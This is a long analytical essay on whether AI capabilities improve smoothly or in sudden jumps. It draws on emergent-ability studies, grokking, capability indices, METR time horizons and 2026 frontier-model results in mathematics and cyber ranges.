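Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made years earlier. The post's few examples include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. Byrnes also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, had stayed unproved for years despite a million-dollar prize, and that many proofs look simple afterwards although they were very hard to find. The comparison with mathematics supports the claim that a discovery can take a long time even when many people want it, but not that its practical use will follow within two years.

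AI Impacts' explanation for smooth progress is a good objection here. People are searching extremely hard for better AI and keep finding small improvements, so a new method has to beat existing methods that are always getting better. Its first version will probably have flaws that take time to fix. Language models have a fairly simple core too, which a 30-page guide could explain, but researchers needed years to turn it into a capable system. Developers could also combine a brain-like algorithm with language models or train it on human writing, which would make it useful sooner.

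The superconductor in the survey is a useful test because it came from a surprise in basic science. Theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, 26 years ahead of the trend. The next year, a related material did so at more than 90 degrees. As Christiano would expect, a less impressive version came first, but it gave only a year's warning, and the average rate of improvement rose about fourteenfold.

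### What drove deep learning

Deep learning, the method behind current AI, has progressed less abruptly so far. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made it famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on just two years of earlier results. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post by Byrnes, lists three estimates, which imply that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every six to eight months.

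Such steady gains may owe more to a few big ideas than to many small ones. By one estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They attribute most of the improvement to innovations that help more as computing power increases. The benefits of these innovations may therefore have arrived gradually because developers bought more computers every year.

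Such an idea could cause a jump if developers found it late. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency at today's scale, and its advantage doubles again with each tenfold increase in computing power. If developers adopt it now, their gain starts at a factor of 2 and grows to 32 over four such increases. If they find it only after the fourth increase, they gain the full factor of 32 at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of these methods as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

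In a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes replies that any long series of improvements in language models came from their dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like system would not share. Byrnes expects such a system to need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. The forecast of a sudden jump relies heavily on that guess. If training needed a large data centre, developers would have to raise money and would probably have to show investors weaker versions first.

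The forecast also assumes that language models will remain useful tools and never become independent researchers. Their results in mathematics since then make this assumption less likely to hold. If they continue to improve, a new kind of AI would arrive when very capable systems already existed, and its advantage over them would be smaller than its advantage over people. Byrnes thinks the new AI would still be able to crush or outbid all the earlier systems.

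## Do AI models gain abilities suddenly as training scales up?

To find out when a particular skill appears, machine-learning researchers can train a series of models that differ only in size, or save copies of one model throughout its training, and test each one. Much of this work concerns *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones without visible gradual improvement.

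*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of examples of sudden gains. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, until one trained with about 2 × 10²² computing operations did far better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. Some techniques also worked only past a certain amount of training. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only above about 10²³ operations.

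A model's failure at a task can be misleading about the limits of its design. GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times as much training computation.

The model size at which an ability appears depends on the training data and method as well as on the ability itself. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 tests where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had not. Researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions worked only at 68 billion parameters, but others soon made it work at 11 billion and then at 1.3 billion.

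### Does the scoring create the jump?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A language model produces its answer one *token* (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. Its *loss* is its average prediction error, and it gives the right token a probability of e^(−loss). As models grow, their loss falls smoothly.

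Suppose a model has to add two four-digit numbers, and the answer has five digits, each of which is one token. Suppose also that the model's loss halves whenever its number of parameters rises tenfold. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic follows Schaeffer and colleagues.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Average wrong digits, out of 5 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
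|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The last column is the third column raised to the fifth power, because all five steps in a chain must go right. On a test of 20 sums, the two smallest models would probably get none right, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly at around 10 billion parameters, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily as the models get larger.

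GPT-3 behaved much like this. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none. They also created a jump on purpose, by counting an image classifier as successful only if it labelled several images correctly in a row.

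But someone who needs the sum needs all five digits right, because one wrong digit can put the answer out by thousands. For that person, the rise from 2% to 37% is real. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy may also be all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument mainly affects whether the rise should come as a surprise, because anyone who had tracked the number of wrong digits could have forecast it.

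Such forecasts can work very well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Performance on individual problems could get worse even as the average improved smoothly, so the method is less reliable for any one task.

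Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these tests are all-or-nothing too. A model gets full marks as soon as it rates the right option highest, even if the probability it gives that option has barely changed. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

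### Jumps that survive better scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and ran 12 tests on copies of each model saved during training. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese), models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%.

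Finer scoring did not remove the threshold on the two exams. The probability that models gave to the right option also stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that this can happen before a model knows any answers. On questions with four options, a model that always gives the first option 100% averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by learning to guess evenly. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, unless its scores were better than even guessing would give.

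Scores rose gradually past the threshold, so the curve bends but does not jump. The shared threshold is also less surprising because two of the four tests are exams of the same type and the other two contain the same problems in different languages. The value of 2.2 is not universal, since loss depends on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens.

Other thresholds come from a model's structure. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule can't remove such a limit. But the minimum depends on the task's difficulty, so a growing model might pass a series of small thresholds instead of one large one.

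### Grokking

Sometimes a network learns to answer the questions it trains on and only much later, with no change in the training, becomes able to answer new ones. Researchers call this *grokking*. The best-studied case is addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 13 on this clock, because 126 is 13 hours past a full turn. A small network trained on some of these sums soon gets those right, but its accuracy on the rest stays low for a long time before rising sharply.

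*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) explains how the trained network does this. The network treats numbers as rotations around a circle and combines them with trigonometric identities, using only a few frequencies of rotation. The researchers tracked this method inside the network in two ways. They removed every frequency except those few and measured how well the network did, and they removed only those few and measured how much worse it got. Both measures changed continuously before the jump.

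They divided training into three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. In the second phase, the general method grows while the memorized answers still interfere with it. Training penalizes large weights, and the general method can produce the right answers with smaller ones, so the network discards the memorized answers in the cleanup phase. Its accuracy on new sums rises sharply during this phase, after the general method has mostly formed.

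The network therefore changes gradually inside, but anyone who sees only its answers sees a new ability appear suddenly. Looking inside gives little warning unless researchers already know what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that they usually derive their measures of internal progress from the finished network, then apply them to copies saved earlier in training. Language models also learn from text far more varied than a table of sums, and usually finish training without memorizing most of it. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might still master one pattern, such as addition, while it has much left to learn about the rest.

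### The role of chance

Most studies of emergence train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

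This can make a smooth change look like a jump. Suppose models of three sizes have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of learning a skill. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 64% chance that the smallest fails to learn the skill and the largest learns it. The skill then seems to appear suddenly at the second or third size, depending on whether the middle model learned it. Another developer who repeats the experiment may see the jump at a different size.

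Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst digit, which varies continuously, and the models still split into two groups. They found one abrupt change in the odds of success, at three layers, where successful models first appeared. Most models of that size still failed. An ability can therefore have a minimum size well below the size at which a typical model gains it.

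The same split appeared in language models with 0.5 billion parameters. Instead of training from scratch, Zhao and colleagues reset part of a finished model 80 times with different seeds and trained it further on news text and exam questions. When 10% of the training data came from the exam, some models scored near zero because they couldn't answer in the required format, while others scored at least as well as guessing. When more than 20% came from the exam, all of them could answer in the required format. Models with 1.5 billion parameters could all do so at 10%. So part of the jump on MMLU may come from learning how to answer, while the knowledge builds up more gradually.

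*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness in full training runs, rather than in partly reset models. It compared ten models of each size from Pythia, a family of open language models. The same ability appeared at different points in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. Developers of the largest models usually can't afford to repeat a training run, so even a perfect forecast might only give them the odds that their model will have a dangerous skill.

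### Why the total looks smooth

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how models' loss could fall smoothly even if they gain skills abruptly. In this account, a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. The model learns the most frequently used skills first, and a few skills are used very often while many are used rarely.

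For a simple version, let the kth most common skill be needed for a fraction 1 / (k(k + 1)) of all tokens. These fractions add up to 1. If each token costs one unit of loss until the model learns the skill it needs, then the loss that remains after n skills is exactly

1 / (n + 1)

The remaining loss is 0.1 after the model learns 9 skills, 0.01 after 99, and 0.001 after 999. This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve that researchers find in real models, although real loss falls more slowly. Learning the hundredth skill takes the model from total failure to complete success on the tokens that need it, but lowers the remaining loss by only 1%, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

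The evidence for this picture is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues sorted a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found that the frequencies of those skills roughly fit the theory. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss of models trained on arithmetic and English text by groups of similar examples, and found frequent breakthroughs hidden by the overall average. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss falls as models grow but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

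In the many-skills model, F(c), the share of tasks an AI can do at level c, rises in a separate step for each skill, and the steps are so spread out that the total looks smooth. But a skill that is rare in the training text can still matter a great deal. A smooth loss curve is therefore good evidence that an AI isn't learning everything at once, but almost no evidence about whether it has just learned one dangerous skill.

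### Can researchers predict when an ability will appear?

Even ordinary forecasts of test scores from a model's loss often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On the rest, scores showed no trend, moved erratically, got worse with scale, reversed direction or rose suddenly. Details such as the number of answer options could also change the shape of the curve.

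Abilities that no existing model has are even harder to forecast. One approach is to measure very rare successes. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would score zero on most tests, but the success rate may already be rising as models get larger. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which measures success rates finely enough that results from small models can predict those of larger ones.

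Snell and colleagues found that giving a model extra training on a task, or *finetuning* it, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They finetuned a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples, then extrapolated back to almost none to predict when a model would acquire the ability without finetuning. They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method worked about four times ahead in training computation on MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, and about twice ahead on two other tests. That is not far enough to predict the abilities of a developer's next model if it uses ten times as much computation as the last. It is also far short of the thousandfold lead that OpenAI had in predicting GPT-4's programming skills, which smaller models already had to some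 degree.

The most precise forecasts are based on a model's internal components. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, it develops a component that reads the previous token. In 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, this component appeared about 975 training steps before induction did, or roughly 15% of the training run. A forecast based on loss gave only about 50 steps' warning. Howe then fixed a rule for predicting induction from the component's appearance before testing it on two new set-ups. Induction appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of 20 runs.

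Howe also tested for false alarms, using models that could never learn induction. In one artificial language, looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, and all ten of these models set off the alarm. Combining the component with an early sign of copying in the model's behavior removed the false alarms. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also reports predicting the onset of induction to within 25% in all six models set aside for testing.

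Researchers have shown that both methods can predict one ability, which was already understood in detail. A developer worried about a new dangerous skill would not know which component to watch for. Finetuning requires less understanding, but it needs examples of the task and may work less well when an AI agent has to combine many skills.

### From single skills to general ability

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, and these experiments measure only capabilities. Each follows one narrow skill, such as addition or answering exam questions. A jump in general ability would require many skills to improve at about the same point. Du and colleagues' results are some evidence against such a jump in the range they studied, because eight of their twelve tests had already been improving for some time when the other four began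 to show progress.

Induction is a possible exception, because it helps with more than copying. According to *The Kinetics of Training*, models become able to learn from patterns in ordinary text at almost the same moment as they acquire induction. Howe also found a very large change when testing Pythia models on repeated random sequences. After about 1 billion tokens of training, having seen a sequence before made almost no difference to how well the models predicted it. By about 2 billion, it made them assign the correct next token a probability thousands of times higher on average. This is the closest thing in these experiments to a missing piece, though the amount of training doubled between the two measurements.

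The models learned induction early, when they could do little else, but the missing-piece argument is about components that models acquire late. To study a late component properly, researchers would have to train many copies of a very capable model, which is too expensive. The best-controlled experiments therefore use models far too weak to test the argument.

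## Have frontier AI models improved smoothly or in jumps?

The best evidence about more capable AI comes from *frontier* models, the strongest that companies have built so far. A new model usually differs from the last in size, data and training method, so it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement. But researchers have scored many of these models on the same tests, so a sudden gain in ability should appear as a jump in their scores.

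### How a capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because early models fail nearly every problem and later ones solve nearly all of them. A *capability index* combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. A widely used one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of this kind in mathematics. The chance that a model solves a problem is

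P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between θ and b. An index of general ability can treat a whole benchmark as one problem with a single difficulty, and predict the share of it that a model will solve. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

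The table shows what the formula predicts for three imaginary benchmarks when a is 0.2.

| Model's ability | Score, difficulty 130 | Score, difficulty 150 | Score, difficulty 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |
| 170 | 99.97% | 98% | 50% |

Ability rises by ten points in each row, but the score on any one benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, climbs quickly, then levels off. On the middle benchmark, one more point of ability adds about five percentage points to a score of 50% but only a third of a percentage point to a score of 2%. A benchmark whose problems are closer together in difficulty has a larger a and a steeper climb.

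We should therefore expect steady progress to produce sudden rises on individual benchmarks. A break in the index is better evidence that ability has jumped, but it isn't conclusive, because an index ranks models more reliably than it measures the distance between them. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) also suggests that an index may be biased towards showing steady progress, since people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do.

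### The break in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models' results and checked how well each curve predicted the later models' results.

On the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, so on this fit progress both jumped and stayed faster afterwards. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is hard to be sure that the trend changed abruptly in 2024.

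WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show a speed-up rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This lets developers train models with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards attempts that succeed. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on skills that are harder to check.

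The break also came at different times for different companies. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Neither company's pace doubled a second time. This looks more like one new training method spreading between companies than a level of ability beyond which all AI improves faster, although the later break could have other causes.

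More evidence for the training method comes from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's figures for pretraining loss, after OpenAI released similar figures. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

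| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was better than either at predicting text but scored well below o3.

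This is the closest match in the record to the missing-piece argument. A model already knew a great deal, and a further stage of training let it use that knowledge much better. But the gain came in steps. The first reasoning model in the table, o1, scored about 15 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 added another 6 or 7. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same pretraining loss rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A cruder version came first and was already useful, as Christiano would predict.

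### How long a task can AI do?

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in human working time, which is easier to picture. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at about four months, which is an eightfold increase per year. It also reports that METR's November 2026 update found continued exponential growth in some abilities.

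For that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that were more open-ended and much longer than before. Models did worse when a task required judgment. When models were asked to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

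Estimates of any particular model's time horizon are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That would be a doubling in two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its horizon might be barely longer than its predecessor's or nearly four doublings longer. METR had few tasks long enough to tell, and people had only guessed how long some of those would take. With such data, we could easily miss a jump of several months' progress between two models, or mistake noise for one.

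The overall trend is more secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

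Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs than shorter ones. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An AI that improved at a steady rate would pass through that range quickly and then seem to slow down.

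### Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix software weaknesses.

On Anthropic's index, the company's best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. This is roughly five months of extra progress, which is very small by AI Impacts' standard for a discontinuity, ten years of extra progress. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only about one point above the trend, within the error bars.

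The gap is smaller when the comparison includes other companies. *How good is Mythos?* (2026) estimates Mythos's score on the public ECI and puts it one to two months ahead of the industry-wide trend, though the estimate is uncertain enough that Mythos may not have been ahead at all. Anthropic's general models had been improving more slowly than the industry's best, so part of the leap was catching up.

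The trend also uses the date each model became generally available, whereas the date for Mythos Preview is when it was announced. Any company could look ahead of the trend by announcing a model early. Companies also have models for some time before anyone outside hears of them. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had an unreleased model in November 2026 that scored well above its best public one.

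#### Was it a leap in hacking?

Mythos Preview became famous for its skill at breaking into software, and estimates of that skill differ even more. *How good is Mythos?* pools several tests and puts the model a median of 0.75 months ahead of the trend, less than its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

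Much of the disagreement arises because there were two versions of Mythos Preview, and some early tests used the weaker one, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The lower estimate includes no successes by any model on a simulated network called Cooling Tower, but the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The other cause is that some tests could no longer distinguish the strongest models. The lower estimate relies most on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. Epoch AI judges that models are close to the highest score they could fairly get on that benchmark (it is nearly saturated). Two models of very different ability would therefore get similar scores, just as models at 160 and 170 do on the easiest benchmark in the table above. Newer and harder tests showed large gaps. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore better, though it applies mainly to exploiting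 weaknesses that someone has already found.

The evidence is much less clear on whether the ability to find new weaknesses jumped. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious weaknesses were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise could reflect a jump in ability or spending on the search, for which Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

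#### The size of the model

According to leaked information, Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If ability depends smoothly on size, the first model in a larger tier should score above the trend line for smaller models, and the next smaller model released after it should fall back on that line. Anthropic's index shows this pattern. On this explanation, cognitive level jumped because Anthropic built a larger model, so the jump is not evidence of a threshold.

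The December figures weaken the explanation based on size. Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outsiders had guessed ten times that number for Mythos Preview, which could still be an exception.

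METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As dprkay quotes it, METR was confident that the company's recent acceleration did not come from training computation growing faster. dprkay suggests this could be reconciled with the fall back to the trend if Mythos Preview used about as much computation as the long-run trend implied and Opus 4.7 used much less. Computation would then explain the difference between the two models better than it explains why Mythos Preview beat the old trend.

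dprkay also had an AI redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. So do other combinations, depending on which models one includes, and the error bars are wide. METR rules out a jump with no change in pace, but outsiders can't check its reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The likeliest reading is a modest jump, partly due to size, alongside a faster trend.

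### A rush of results in mathematics

AI progress over the year was much more striking in mathematics than on any index. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5% on it when it launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

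Steady progress could have produced that whole rise. If ability had increased at a constant rate between the two dates and scores had followed the formula for a capability index, the best score would have been 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 98% at intervals of three and a half months. Seven months before the launch, it would have been 0.2%. The problems were also probably similar in difficulty, because their writers meant all of them to be about as hard as a test could be. The later score is on a revised version of the tier, so the comparison is approximate.

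Progress on unsolved problems came soon after. The forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous single-year record was four.

Open problems are bunched in difficulty, unlike exam questions, because a problem leaves the list once people can solve it. Nearly all that remain are at least slightly too hard for the best mathematicians. An AI could therefore go from solving almost none of them to solving a large share as it moves from just below those mathematicians' level to just above it. As in a contest, the threshold is the human level. An AI also has the advantage of being able to work on every problem at once, whereas the few people able to attempt the hardest ones have to choose.

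The indices support this explanation. The Swedish outlet Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently broken its trend while the ECI and a second index, the MCI, have not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Whatever the reason, general ability seems to have stayed on its recent trend while the number of solved problems grew.

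Smoothly improving ability and bunched problems may not fully explain the rise in djbinder's count. Companies also put far more effort into famous problems once success looked possible, much as Anthropic's partners did with software flaws. A surge in effort would raise the count just as a surge in ability would, and telling them apart would require knowing how many times earlier models had attempted the same problems.

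### The hardest cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers let an AI attempt an attack. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first saw a model complete its small, weakly defended range. The model, Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt, so the result was predictable from the number of steps earlier models completed.

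AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed attempts |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts |

The counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which also reports that an unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions make the absolute result less alarming, but they explain little of the difference between model generations.

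With so few attempts, the true success rate may have risen less than the change from never to always suggests. A model that succeeds 22% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 12 attempts, and a model that succeeds 78% of the time has the same chance of succeeding in all 12. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, the true success rate could have risen from about 22% to 78%.

Even that is a large gain for steady progress. If an attack is a chain of steps that must all succeed, raising its success rate from 22% to 78% requires the error rate per step to fall about sixfold. If errors halve every four months, in line with METR's doubling time for task length, that would take about ten months, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra appeared less than half a year apart.

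The gap could arise because skill at cyber tasks is growing faster than METR's trend for software, or because the newer models are much better at recovering from mistakes, which the simple chain leaves out. Bunched difficulty probably explains why the result looks so absolute, but ability also seems to have grown faster than usual. AISI could help narrow down the explanation by publishing how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed.

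### Real work inside companies

If ability were one quantity, the same progress should show up in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that it doesn't. Using an 80% success rate, it compares what benchmarks imply about task length with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI.

For the same models, the horizons Naam derives from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier in September 2026, the benchmarks imply a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to the choice of tasks, since benchmarks favor problems that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier.

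Critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which could greatly shorten the horizon measured at an 80% success rate. Suppose an AI has a constant chance of failing per minute, and 15% of its tasks are impossible. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it must complete 94% of the rest, which cuts its horizon to about a quarter. If 19% are impossible, it must complete nearly 99% of the rest, and its horizon falls by a factor of about 18. A small number of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap. Critics also object that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead of both companies.

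More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict. If messy tasks were only harder by some fixed factor, both horizons would double at the same rate. A widening gap suggests that the abilities the benchmarks test are improving faster than others that real work also needs. Four months of data from one company can't establish this, but they are consistent with WeirdML's steadier trend and with the weak results on judgment.

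If AI ability lies on a single scale, scores can jump when AI reaches a level of difficulty that many tasks share. This explains the mathematics results well and the cyber range results partly, but it doesn't explain well why progress has been uneven between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't. One possible reason is that AI still lacks a particular ability, such as judgment. If poor judgment is what now limits AI in real work, improving it could make AI's existing skills much more useful.

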